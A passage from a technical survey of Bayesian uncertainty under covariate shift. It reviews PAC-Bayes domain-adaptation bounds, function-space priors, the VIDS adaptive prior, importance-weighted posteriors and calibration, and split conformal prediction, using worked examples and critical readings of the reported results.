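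Adaptation does little harm when there is no shift. On clean CIFAR-10 images, BACS had an accuracy of 96.0% and a log loss of 0.134, compared with 96.1% and 0.122 for the ensemble without adaptation.

### Disagreement among voters

All these methods assume that agreement on the target indicates accuracy. In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) work out how far agreement can guarantee accuracy. PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give bounds on a model's error that hold with a chosen probability. They concern a distribution ρ over classifiers, which Germain and colleagues call voters. They call ρ a posterior because the learner chooses it after seeing the data, but it need not come from Bayes' rule. The theorems compare ρ with a prior π, which is fixed before the data arrive.

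For a two-class problem, three quantities describe ρ in a given domain:

- R is the chance that a randomly drawn voter is wrong on a random case.
- d, the expected disagreement, is the chance that two independently drawn voters give different answers.
- e, the joint error, is the chance that both voters are wrong.

These satisfy R = d/2 + e. Suppose a fraction p of the voters is wrong on some case. Two voters drawn independently disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and are both wrong with probability p². Half the first probability plus the second is p(1 − p) + p² = p, and averaging over cases gives the identity.

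The identity is useful because d depends only on inputs and can be estimated from unlabelled target data, whereas estimating the joint error e requires labels. If 30% of voters are wrong on a target case, then d = 0.42 and e = 0.09. Making all the voters agree brings d to zero, but R falls to zero if they agree on the right answer and rises to 1 if they agree on the wrong one.

Disagreement can be useful when the voters decide by majority. If the average voter's error R is fixed below one half, the majority's error is at most 1 − (1 − 2R)²/(1 − 2d), where d is the voters' expected disagreement. With R = 0.3, raising d from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers this limit from 0.60 to 0.20, because voters who disagree more make fewer errors in common. Lowering disagreement therefore helps only if it also lowers the average voter's error.

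#### The first bound and what it leaves out

Germain and colleagues define the domain disagreement of ρ as the difference between its expected disagreements on target and source:

dis = |d_T − d_S|

Writing the identity for each domain and subtracting gives their first bound:

R_T ≤ R_S + ½ dis + λ, where λ = |e_T − e_S|

Suppose voters have a source error of 0.10 and disagree on 12% of source cases and 30% of target cases. The difference between the two disagreement rates, dis, is 0.18. The bound on their target error adds half of dis and a term λ to the source error, giving 0.10 + 0.09 + λ = 0.19 + λ. Computing λ requires target labels because it contains the target joint error. An earlier version of the bound added all of dis and became uninformative when source and target were the same, a problem this version corrects.

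A posterior concentrated on a single voter shows how much λ can hide. A voter always agrees with itself, so d_S, d_T and dis are all zero, however different the two domains are. With one voter the joint error is also just the error, so the bound becomes

R_T ≤ R_S + |R_T − R_S|

If the voter is wrong on 5% of source cases and 60% of target cases, the terms the researchers can estimate add up to 0.05 and λ is 0.55. The bound is true, but all of the information about the target is in λ, which they can't estimate. The model in the opening medical case is confident but wrong in this way, and no measure of disagreement will detect the error.

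#### A bound with a density ratio

The second bound keeps the target disagreement and replaces the unknown target joint error with a reweighted source joint error:

R_T ≤ ½ d_T + β_q × e_S^(1 − 1/q) + η

The factor β_q is the source average of (target density/source density)^q, raised to the power 1/q, where q is a constant. Both densities are for inputs and labels together, so β_q also grows when the labels change. The last term, η, is the probability of a target case of a kind that never occurs in the source, multiplied by the highest error rate of any voter on such cases.

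Under covariate shift the label part cancels, and β_q depends only on the density ratio r(x). In the running example, r(x) = exp(x − 9) and the inputs are normally distributed, so β_q = exp(2q − 2). Suppose a classifier with a source joint error of 1% replaces the regression model. With q = 2, the middle term is 7.4 × √0.01 = 0.74. The best choice of q, about 1.5, lowers it to 0.59. A guarantee that allows more than 59% errors in a two-class problem is useless, even though the shift is only two standard deviations and the exact density ratio is known.

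The bound is most useful as a guide to training. β_q and η do not depend on ρ, so a learner can leave η out of the optimisation without changing which ρ is best. In the first bound, λ does depend on ρ, so a change to ρ that lowers the terms the learner can measure may raise λ by more.

For finite samples, the bounds need extra terms. In the versions below, R_S, dis, d_T and e_S are averages over the samples, KL is KL[ρ || π], and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every ρ at once. The first requires n source cases and n target cases:

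R_T ≤ ω′R_S + ½a′ dis + (ω′/ω + a′/a)(KL + ln(3/δ))/n + λ + ½(a′ − 1)

where ω′ = ω/(1 − exp(−ω)) and a′ = 2a/(1 − exp(−2a)), for any positive constants ω and a.

The second allows n source and m target cases, and takes q to infinity, so that β is the largest value of the density ratio:

R_T ≤ ½c′d_T + b′e_S + η + (c′/(mc) + b′/(nb))(2KL + ln(2/δ))

where c′ = c/(1 − exp(−c)) and b′ = βb/(1 − exp(−b)), for any positive constants b and c. With 2,000 cases from each domain, KL = 10, δ = 0.05, β = 3 and b = c = 0.5, the last term adds 0.12 to the bound. In the running example β is infinite, because exp(x − 9) has no maximum, and this version gives no guarantee at all.

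#### From the bound to a learning objective

Germain and colleagues turn the second bound into an algorithm called DALC (Domain Adaptation of Linear Classifiers). Each voter predicts the sign of w′ · x, where w′ is a weight vector. Under ρ, w′ is normally distributed with mean w and variance 1 in every direction. Under π, it has the same variance but mean zero. KL is then half the squared length of w.

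Let u = w · x/|x|, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A random voter gives a positive answer with probability Φ(u), so two voters disagree with probability 2Φ(u)Φ(−u). If the true label y is +1 or −1, both are wrong with probability Φ(−yu)². Dropping the parts of the bound that don't depend on w leaves

minimise C × ∑ 2Φ(u)Φ(−u) over target inputs + B × ∑ Φ(−yu)² over source cases + |w|²

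The expected disagreement for an input is 0.50 on the decision boundary, 0.27 at u = 1 and 0.04 at u = 2. The first sum therefore pushes the boundary into regions with few target inputs. The second keeps the classifier accurate on source labels, though a large enough reduction in target disagreement can outweigh a few source errors.

B now includes the unknown β, and the user must choose B without target labels. Germain and colleagues do this by reverse validation. They train a classifier on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, then use it to predict labels for the target inputs. Next, they train a second classifier to adapt from target to source, using those predicted labels. They keep the settings whose second classifier best predicts held-out source labels. If the second classifier predicts these labels well, that is indirect evidence that the first labelled the target inputs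 correctly.

The first bound leads to a different algorithm, PBDA, which ignores λ and penalises source error and any difference between source and target disagreement (the domain disagreement). A two-dimensional artificial example shows the consequence. The positive cases have the same distribution in both domains, but the negative cases are centred on (−1, 1) in the source and (1, 1) in the target. The best target boundary is tilted by 45 degrees from the best source boundary. DALC can find the tilted boundary because target disagreement is close to its lowest value there, but domain disagreement is close to its lowest at the source boundary, so PBDA stays there whatever weights the user chooses.

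#### Results on product reviews

The main test was to predict whether an Amazon review of a book, DVD, electronics product or kitchen appliance gave more than three stars. Each of the twelve ordered pairs of product types was one transfer task, with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The table shows the average error rate, in percent, on separate target reviews.

| Method | Uses target inputs | Average error (%) |
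|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | No | 23.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, source only | No | 22.6 |
| CODA | Yes | 21.0 |
| PBDA | Yes | 20.8 |
| DASVM | Yes | 20.4 |
| DALC | Yes | 20.0 |

CODA and DASVM, older methods that repeatedly add information from the target set to the classifier, both took at least five times as long to run as DALC. DALC made fewer errors than the source-only PAC-Bayes method on ten of the twelve transfers. A third of its average advantage comes from the transfer from kitchen appliances to electronics, where the source-only method had an error of 23.5%, compared with 14.9% for an ordinary support vector machine.

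Germain and colleagues conclude that DALC significantly outperforms PBDA, but their test gave a probability of 89.5% that it is better, below the usual 95%. The results support using target inputs for this task more clearly than they support either bound. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether disagreement among the voters identified the reviews that DALC got wrong.

### When to raise uncertainty and when to lower it

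Lowering uncertainty on target data works if the target classes form separate groups and the source model already classifies most of each group correctly. Raising it works if predictions get worse as inputs become less like the source data. Unlabelled inputs can show whether there are groups and how far they are from the source data, but not which class a group belongs to or how wrong the model is about it.

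Mortality prediction violates the first condition. Suppose 30% of the patients with a certain record die, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the survivors. The right prediction is 0.30, with an entropy of 0.61. Changing it to 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.20, so an entropy penalty would favour the change. But the expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 0.93, and the patients' predicted risk falls below the 15% at which doctors in the earlier simulated decision would treat them. The saved posterior in BACS might counteract such a change, but the assumption behind the entropy factor is still false for these patients.

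The second condition fails when the two populations differ in something irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose the patient records include a code for the laboratory that did the blood test, and no laboratory serves both countries. The code has no effect on survival, and a model that ignores it predicts equally well in both. But the code identifies every British patient, so the density ratio has no upper limit, and a penalty like the one in transductive dropout would raise the variance for all of them. Doctors would then see wide intervals around good predictions, with no indication of which patients needed further review.

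Lowering entropy is reasonable for photographs of distinct objects, and the corruption results support it if the model averages several networks and has some protection against collapse. Raising epistemic uncertainty is the safer default for patient outcomes, where people with identical records often fare differently, provided someone removes inputs that only identify the country.

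## Priors that depend on target inputs

In transductive dropout, the penalty pushes the variance at a target input towards a value that depends on the density ratio, which is unrelated to the scale of the labels. A prior can also raise uncertainty at chosen inputs, and it lets the modeller decide in advance how large that uncertainty should be. But neural networks normally have priors over their weights, and it is hard to tell what these imply about any particular prediction.

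### From weights to predictions

In a two-class network, the last layer might multiply 100 features by 100 weights and add the results to give a score. If every feature is about 1 in size and every weight has an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. A score beyond ±2.94 gives one class a probability above 0.95, so 77% of networks drawn from this prior give a probability that high before training on any labels. If the weights' standard deviation is 0.1 instead, 0.3% of networks do.

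A standard deviation of 1 implies a strong belief about predictions here, even though it looks vague. That belief would change if the layer had more features. It also differs between inputs in a way that nobody chose, because doubling an input's features doubles the standard deviation of its score.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore treat inference as a problem about functions. Each setting of the weights gives a function f from inputs to outputs, so a distribution over weights implies a distribution over functions. They maximise

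E[log p(labels | f)] − KL[q(f) || p(f)]

This objective has the same form as the ELBO, except that the divergence is between distributions over functions. Different weights can produce the same function, so this divergence is never larger than the one between the corresponding distributions over weights.

The second term cannot be computed directly because a function has a value at every possible input. It equals the largest divergence between q and p on any finite set of inputs. Rudner and colleagues estimate it by drawing a few sets of unlabelled inputs, called context points, at each training step and taking the largest divergence among those sets. They admit that the estimate is crude, but it pushes q towards the prior at the context points.

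### Linearising the network

Computing the divergence at a context point requires the distribution of the network's output there, which has no simple form even when the weights are normal. Rudner and colleagues replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the mean weights m:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(θ − m)

where J(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If the weights have covariance S, the approximate output is normal with mean f(x; m) and variance J(x)SJ(x)ᵀ. The outputs at two inputs x and x′ have covariance J(x)SJ(x′)ᵀ.

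Suppose a toy network has one weight, θ, and outputs θ²x, where θ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. At x = 3, the derivative with respect to θ at its mean is 12, so the approximation gives a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The exact mean is 12.03. If the standard deviation of θ is 1, the approximate mean is still 12 but the exact mean is 15. The approximation is therefore worst for wide distributions, which is a problem because the priors of interest here are wide. Rudner and colleagues use it only for the divergence and make predictions with the original network. To save computation, they also compute the variance from the last layer's weights alone and represent the earlier layers by one random draw.

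With normal outputs the divergence has a formula. If the output at one context point has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the prior there has mean zero and standard deviation τ, it is

log(τ/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½

Suppose τ is 3 and a two-class network gives a context point a score of 6 ± 0.5. The averaged probability is 0.997 and the divergence is 3.3. If training changes the score to 2 ± 2.5, the probability falls to 0.74 and the divergence to 0.25.

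The divergence is zero when the output has the same mean and variance as the prior. The preferred variance is therefore τ², which the modeller chose. It stays τ² if the number of context points doubles, whereas under the transductive penalty, doubling the number of target inputs doubled the preferred variance.

### Comparisons on images and retina scans

Rudner and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, mildly corrupted images and photographs of house numbers. For context points, they tried either images of a single random colour or photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. The AUROC column measures how well uncertainty separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

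| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | ECE, clean | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 93.2 | 0.043 | 0.947 | 78.9 |
| Mean-field | 90.0 | 0.040 | 0.921 | 79.4 |
| MC dropout | 93.6 | 0.040 | 0.924 | 80.1 |
| Function-space, single colours | 93.4 | 0.034 | 0.948 | 80.8 |
| Function-space, CIFAR-100 | 93.6 | 0.026 | 0.981 | 81.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.1 | 0.019 | 0.980 | 81.2 |

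The choice of context points matters a great deal. The function-space network was no better than a point estimate at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar when the context points were single colours, but it matched the deep ensemble when they were real photographs. Neither set of context points contained house numbers. The ensemble needed no extra data and was better calibrated on clean images, but it required training several networks. The comparison doesn't include calibration on the corrupted images.

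A test on retina scans is closer to the opening medical case. The networks were trained to detect diabetic eye disease on scans from American patients, then tested on scans from India taken with different equipment. The table gives the accuracy on the Indian scans left after a doctor takes over the most uncertain ones.

| Method | No referral (%) | Half referred (%) | 70% referred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
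| Point estimate | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Mean-field | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| MC dropout | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Function-space | 87.6 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Ensemble of three | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |

Mean-field inference was the least accurate method without referrals, but it became more accurate than the function-space network once half of the scans went to doctors, because it tended to be more uncertain about the scans it got wrong. Rudner and colleagues' statement that only MC dropout outperformed their function-space method on the retina tasks therefore doesn't match these figures.

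### Untested molecules as context points

Drug discovery suits this approach because chemists have labels for a few thousand molecules and structures for millions more. In *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023) predicted whether a molecule stops malaria parasites from developing in the liver. After removing likely false positives, they had 8,150 labelled molecules, 849 of them active. Their context points came from two million unlabelled molecules in ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds. These excluded the test molecules, so the prior raised uncertainty across drug-like molecules in general rather than in a known target domain.

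They split the labelled data in four ways. A random split produces no shift. A scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core structure together. A weight split separates light molecules from heavy ones, which also changes the share that is active. A spectral split groups molecules by similarity and makes the training and test groups as different as possible. For each split, they tuned every model on a validation set made by splitting the training data again in the same way.

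The table gives the AUROC for predicting activity, averaged over ten training runs. Each cell has two figures because the team described molecules by two lists of substructures, extended-connectivity fingerprints and RDKit fingerprints. The shift column measures the distance between training and test molecules.

| Split | Shift | Logistic regression | Single network | Ensemble of five | Function-space |
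|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.704 / 0.687 | 0.720 / 0.692 | 0.720 / 0.710 | 0.708 / 0.681 |
| Scaffold | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.684 / 0.698 | 0.625 / 0.631 | 0.679 / 0.697 | 0.657 / 0.701 |
| Weight | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.626 / 0.632 | 0.614 / 0.577 | 0.644 / 0.594 | 0.650 / 0.643 |
| Spectral | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.583 / 0.551 | 0.574 / 0.571 | 0.589 / 0.571 | 0.606 / 0.603 |

The function-space network had the highest AUROC on the two splits with the largest shifts, ahead of random forests, networks pretrained on unlabelled molecules and four domain-adaptation methods. The single network and the ensemble's members had the same range of architectures as the function-space network, so its improvement over them probably comes from the prior. But on the spectral split the best AUROC was only about 0.1 above chance, and on the random split the ensemble did better than the function-space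 network with both fingerprints.

Calibration improved less consistently. On the weight split, the function-space network's Brier scores were 0.047 and 0.048, against 0.048 and 0.052 for the ensemble. On the spectral split, its score was better with one fingerprint (0.130 against 0.133) and worse with the other (0.112 against 0.110).

The prior's mean may be partly responsible. Klarner and colleagues set the average score at context points to about zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of activity, although only about 10% of the labelled molecules were active. A molecule unlike any in the training data is still probably inactive, and a mean score of about −2.2 would have given it about a 10% chance of activity.

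The second test used data from the drug company Merck, in which the test molecules came later than the training molecules. Klarner and colleagues took the three data sets with the largest shifts and used molecules from the other twelve as context points. The function-space network had the lowest average squared error on all three, but the comparison included no ensemble and did not measure uncertainty. They call the margins statistically significant, which seems too strong for the smallest of the three shifts, where the network's error was 0.387 ± 0.012 against 0.399 ± 0.006 with the better of the two molecular descriptions.

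When they varied the settings, larger prior variances were associated with better test results, while the number of context points mattered less. Each training step processes the context points as well as the labelled batch, but they kept the two about the same size, so the extra computation was manageable compared with training an ensemble.

### Training on unfamiliar inputs

A simpler variant is to add out-of-distribution inputs to the training data, as Kristiadi and colleagues propose in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*. In a two-class problem, one could label each such input as half one class and half the other. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 1.52 for a prediction of 0.95.

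This method needs no divergence between functions and no linearisation. But it trains every setting of the weights to predict 50%, so the settings agree with each other and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. A wide prior over functions lets the settings disagree, which better represents a lack of knowledge.

### A prior for each new input

Slavutsky and Blei go further and give each new input its own prior. Their method, VIDS (variational inference under distribution shift), defines the prior through an energy function of the parameters. For class labels, with source inputs x₁ to x_N and a new input x*, the energy is

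E(θ) = ∑ᵢ ∑_y log p(y | xᵢ, θ) + ∑_y log p(y | x*, θ)

and the prior is proportional to exp(E(θ)). The inner sums run over every possible label, so the prior uses no real labels.

If there are two classes and p is the predicted probability of one of them, the new patient's input adds log p + log(1 − p) to the log prior. This is −1.39 at p = 0.5 and −3.05 at p = 0.95. A parameter setting that predicts 0.5 for the new patient therefore gets about five times the prior weight of one that predicts 0.95, if their predictions for all other patients are the same.

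The formula can also be read as adding invented data. The contribution from x* is what two extra patients with the same record would add to the log-likelihood if one died and the other survived. Training on half-and-half labels uses the same quantity, divided by −2, but VIDS uses it to define a distribution over θ, and that distribution can stay wide.

The width of the distribution of the score at x* depends on the source labels. If they leave the score completely undetermined, as in Slavutsky and Blei's example of an input that never varied in training, the prior density of the score is proportional to p(1 − p), which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and it doesn't depend on the network's number of features.

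If the source labels give a confident prediction at x*, the extra term has little effect. Suppose that without the term, the posterior for the score is normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5. Including it lowers the averaged probability from 0.997 to 0.996. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, including the term lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.74. The adaptive prior therefore increases uncertainty where the posterior is already uncertain, but it can't correct a posterior that is confident and wrong, which was the original problem.

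### The weight of the prior

The energy also includes every source input, and taken literally this has a drastic effect. It adds one invented death and one invented survival for each real patient. If 10% of a large group of identical patients died, the prediction for that group is

(0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.37

however many patients there are. A flexible model could never settle on a prediction below one third or above two thirds.

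Slavutsky and Blei avoid this in practice by multiplying the divergence from the prior by a small constant, between 0.001 and 0.01 depending on the experiment. If the fit term is a sum over patients, as in their formula, a constant of 0.005 lowers the prediction to 10.4%. But it also in effect counts each real label 200 times, which makes the posterior about 14 times too narrow wherever the labels are informative. In directions that the labels leave undetermined, the prior keeps its full effect because the labels provide no evidence to outweigh it.

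For numerical labels, the sum over labels becomes an integral over a chosen range, with a noise variance of 1. In this case, x* contributes a normal prior on the prediction, centred on the middle of the range, with a variance of one over the range's width. In the running example, a range from 1 to 4 gives a prior of 2.5 ± 0.58 at every new input, but the true value at x = 13 is 5.2, more than four standard deviations away. Widening the range makes this prior narrower, the opposite of what a modeller would expect. If the code averages over sampled labels instead of integrating, the prior's standard deviation is 1 for any range.

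### Learning from resampled source data

Fitting a separate posterior for each new patient would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a network to output the posterior. They first train an ordinary network and keep all but its last layer as a fixed feature extractor. A second network takes the average features of the source inputs and the features of the new input, and outputs a mean and a variance for each last-layer weight. To make a prediction, VIDS draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages the resulting predictions.

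The second network must be trained on shifted data, but VIDS doesn't assume that any target inputs are available during training, so Slavutsky and Blei imitate shift by resampling. They repeatedly draw a training set and a small test set from the source data, with replacement, and call each pair an environment. A test set of 20 to 50 cases will often differ from the source by chance, for example by having too many or too few old patients.

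The objective sums the ELBOs from all environments, since nobody knows which one resembles the target. It also includes a term for the variance of the ELBOs, so that the posterior does about equally well in each environment. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which should presumably be a minus, because the algorithm maximises the objective and a plus would reward unequal results.

They prove that a large enough set of environments will include one close to the target, if the source data cover every region where target inputs occur. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are over 80, and a sample of ten source patients counts as close if four, five or six are over 80. About 1.3% of samples qualify, so 233 samples give a 95% chance of at least one. The experiments drew 10 or 30 new environments at every training step, for a total of 250 to 1,500. That would be enough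 for this example, which has two age groups, but images can differ in far more ways.

Resampling can't produce inputs that the source data lack. In the running example, the average of 20 source points has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the target mean is nine such standard deviations from the source mean. The proof applies only to the part of the target that lies within the source data. The second network is also trained only on inputs from the source data, so it has to extrapolate at x = 13.

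### Experiments with the adaptive prior

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with three distance-based baselines, SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers (DUL), but not with a deep ensemble. They also report no results for VIDS with a fixed prior or without the resampled environments, so we can't tell which part of the method produced the results.

One simulated test has a single input x between 0 and 1. The probability of the positive class rises from near 0 to near 1, and the training data leave out the middle, from 0.3 to 0.7.

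| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.880 | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.844 | 0.099 |

These are the only calibration figures in the paper, including its appendix. The test also suits the prior unusually well, because the true probability at the centre of the gap is 0.5, the value the prior favours at new inputs. A harder test would leave out the two ends, where the right answer is nearly certain. Slavutsky and Blei describe a shift of that kind and argue that predictions should stay good there, but don't test it.

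In a simulated regression, the noise grows with x and the target inputs extend twice as far as the source inputs. VIDS had a typical error of 0.068, against 0.081 for DUL. The paper also credits VIDS with capturing the growing noise, based on a plot of its intervals. But VIDS estimates uncertainty from the spread of predictions across posterior samples. That spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, while the noise is aleatoric, so a resemblance between them isn't evidence that the intervals are right.

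The tests on real data used three sources:

- For corrupted CIFAR-10, 90% of the 5,000 training images were clean and 10% were corrupted, and the test set reversed the proportions. The corruptions were two kinds of blur and a change of contrast.
- For CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the team chose a feature such as heavy makeup and reduced its share from 90% of the 500 training images to 10% of the test images. The task was to recognise a different feature, such as whether the person was a man.
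- For three UCI regression data sets (Boston, Concrete and Wine), they divided the inputs into two clusters and took most of the training data from one and most of the test data from the other.

VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six image tests and the lowest average error on the three regression sets. But the paper reports no calibration error, log predictive density or interval coverage for any of the real data, so its claim of better uncertainty estimates rests on the simulations.

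The shifts were also milder than those that motivate the method. When 10% of the training images were corrupted, the network was trained on 500 labelled examples of the corruption, and the density ratio was about 9 for corrupted images and one ninth for clean ones. The team used a separate shift, such as pixelation for CIFAR-10, to choose the settings for the image tests. This requires labelled examples of a similar shift, as does Zhou and Levine's method.

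### Whether a prior may depend on test inputs

A patient's record is not a label, so using it to set a prior is not cheating, as using test labels would be. The covariance-based prior of Izmailov and colleagues already uses source inputs. Consistency is a harder requirement: if a new patient's record changes beliefs about θ, the record should be informative about θ under some joint model of records and parameters. In such a model, the priors for all possible new records must average to the prior held before the record arrived. Slavutsky and Blei define the prior for each new input separately and don't show that it meets this condition.

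Adding more new inputs to the energy can create false certainty. Suppose again that the source labels leave the score for one kind of patient undetermined. With one such patient in the energy, the probability of death is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29. The standard deviation falls to 0.22 with two identical patients and to 0.035 with 100. The average stays at 50%, so with 100 patients the risk appears almost certain to be 50%, even though no labels have been added.

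VIDS avoids this by putting only one new patient in each prior. Every patient then has a different distribution over θ, so predictions about groups of similar patients can look far too certain, as with transductive dropout.

In principle, function-space priors have no such inconsistency, because the prior is the same for every patient and the context points only determine where the algorithm checks it. If q could match the exact posterior and the algorithm could check every input, the choice of context points would make no difference. In practice, the choice made a large difference on the house-number images, so the context points act as part of the prior.

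Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, make that role explicit. They invent a label of zero for the score at each context point and apply Bayes' rule to these invented data. The resulting posterior then serves as the prior for the real data. Its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

−(a/2) fᵀK⁻¹f − (b/2)|θ|²

for each class, with the weight term counted once. Here f lists the scores at the context points, a and b are constants, and K records how similar the points' features are. For two context points with a single feature equal to 1, scores of 1 and −1 incur three times the penalty of scores of 1 and 1, because similar inputs should have similar scores.

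This use of Bayes' rule is valid as long as the context points and their invented labels are fixed before anyone looks at the real labels. The researchers in the opening case could use the second country's patient records as context points and get one posterior for all patients. They would still have to choose the prior's mean and variance without any outcomes from that country, and retrain the model if later patients looked very different.

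## Correcting posteriors and prediction sets with density ratios

Function-space and adaptive priors change a model's assumptions before it is trained on any labels. Importance weighting keeps the prior and reweights the source labels so that the labelled data resemble the target population. The same weights can correct the probabilities or intervals of a trained model.

### Weighting the likelihood

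In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira multiplies each source case's log-likelihood by its density ratio:

∑ᵢ r(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Combining this sum with a prior gives a weighted posterior, proportional to

p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^r(xᵢ)

Shimodaira shows that with enough data the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true relation between inputs and labels, but equal weights are best for a correct model. For moderate samples the best choice lies between the two, and he selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

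The straight-line model in the running example is misspecified. With unlimited source data, its ordinary posterior narrows to the line that best fits the source, while the weighted posterior narrows to the one that best fits the target. Weighting lowers the root-mean-square distance from the true curve over target inputs from 0.42 to 0.38. The gain is small because no straight line follows the curve well. The predictive standard deviation is still 0.1, so the predictions remain far too confident.

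With few labels, the weighted posterior is overconfident for a second reason. A label with a weight of 12 counts as twelve independent labels that agree, even though only one was observed, so the result isn't the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the actual data.

### What the weights cost

A common rule of thumb for the information left after weighting is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

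With equal weights, this equals the number of cases, n. The average density ratio over the source is 1, so for large samples the formula is approximately n divided by the average squared ratio.

Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are over 80. The older patients get a weight of 5 and the younger ones 0.56. The average squared weight is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 2.8, so 1,000 source patients provide about as much information as 360 target patients.

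The running example is much worse. Its ratio is exp(x − 9), and the average of exp(2x) for a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 4 is exp(2 × 7 + 2 × 4) = exp(22). The average squared ratio is therefore

exp(22 − 18) = exp(4) ≈ 55

and the 50 source points are worth 50/55, or about one target point.

The effective sample size calculated from a typical sample is misleadingly high, because the sample lacks the rare points that would have enormous weights. Most of that average of 55 comes from inputs around x = 15, and only about one source point in 30,000 lies above 15. For 50 points spread evenly over the source distribution, the formula gives an effective sample size of about six.

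The weighted posterior does not reflect this loss, because its width depends on the total weight, which averages 50. For a model that estimates only an average label, the posterior's standard deviation would be too small by a factor of √55, or about seven. Scaling the weights down to sum to the effective sample size would widen the posterior, but with one effective point it would then depend mostly on the prior.

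### Estimating the ratio

In practice the two densities are unknown. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* warns that estimating each density separately and then taking the ratio tends to perform poorly, because density estimation is hard.

The usual alternative is to train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is

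(n/m) × p/(1 − p)

where n and m are the numbers of source and target inputs. The variance penalty in transductive dropout has the same ratio as its optimum, up to a constant, but here the estimate only sets weights. In most uses the factor n/m cancels.

Small errors in the classifier matter most where p is close to 1. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. A very flexible classifier may return exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. A laboratory code that identifies the country causes the same problem even with a perfect classifier.

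However, the classifier is easier to check than the model it corrects, because the researchers in the opening medical case know which patients are British but not whether those patients died. They can hold back some records from both countries and see whether about nine in ten inputs with p near 0.9 come from the target.

### Recalibration with weights

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant T. Setting T requires held-out labelled cases, on which the analyst finds the value that gives the lowest log loss. In a two-class problem, for example, T = 2 reduces a score of 6 to 3 and the corresponding probability from 0.998 to 0.95. Dividing every score by the same constant never changes the predicted class.

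Fitting the temperature T on held-out source cases calibrates the model for the source, but not necessarily for the target. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, weight each held-out case's loss by its density ratio to estimate the loss on the target.

In the example of patients over 80, a model might give every prediction a confidence of 95%, from a score of 3, but be right for 95% of younger patients and only 75% of older ones. Its accuracy on the source is 93%, so ordinary temperature scaling gives T = 1.16 and lowers the confidence to 93%. Weighting makes the older patients count for half, as they do in the target, which gives T = 1.73 and a confidence of 85%. This matches the average accuracy on the target, but a single temperature gives both groups the same confidence here, and 85% is too low for the younger patients and too high for the older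 ones.

Pampari and Ermon tested 20 transfers between sets of images, such as from product photographs to clip art, using networks that were standard in 2020. They also applied weights to Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs and so has more parameters. The table shows their reported ECE, averaged over the 20 transfers.

| Labels used for calibration | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
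|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Source, unweighted | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| Source, weighted | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Target | 0.040 | 0.057 |

Weighting improved Platt scaling on 18 of the 20 transfers but temperature scaling on only 11. For both methods, a fairly small set of target labels would have helped more than the weights.

Part of the remaining gap comes from errors in the weights. In a separate experiment on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Pampari and Ermon knew the correct weights, and for one pair weighting cut temperature scaling's ECE from 0.124 to 0.030, close to the 0.027 that target labels gave. Adding enough noise to the weights made the result worse than no calibration. They made these data sets by changing the proportions of the two classes, which they call covariate shift but is usually defined as label shift. The good result therefore shows what correct weights can do, but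 it doesn't test the covariate shift method.

For the 20 transfers, they estimated the ratio from a network's internal features instead of from the images. For most of them, the network had been trained to make source and target features look alike. This training keeps the weights moderate but removes some of the difference that the weights should correct. If the features matched perfectly, every weight would be 1 and the method would reduce to ordinary temperature scaling.

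### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a probability with a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate. In the split version, the analyst trains a model and scores how badly it does on each of n labelled calibration cases held out from training. For a numerical label, the score can be the absolute error. For 80% coverage, the half-width of the interval around each new prediction is then the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.8 × (n + 1) rounded up.

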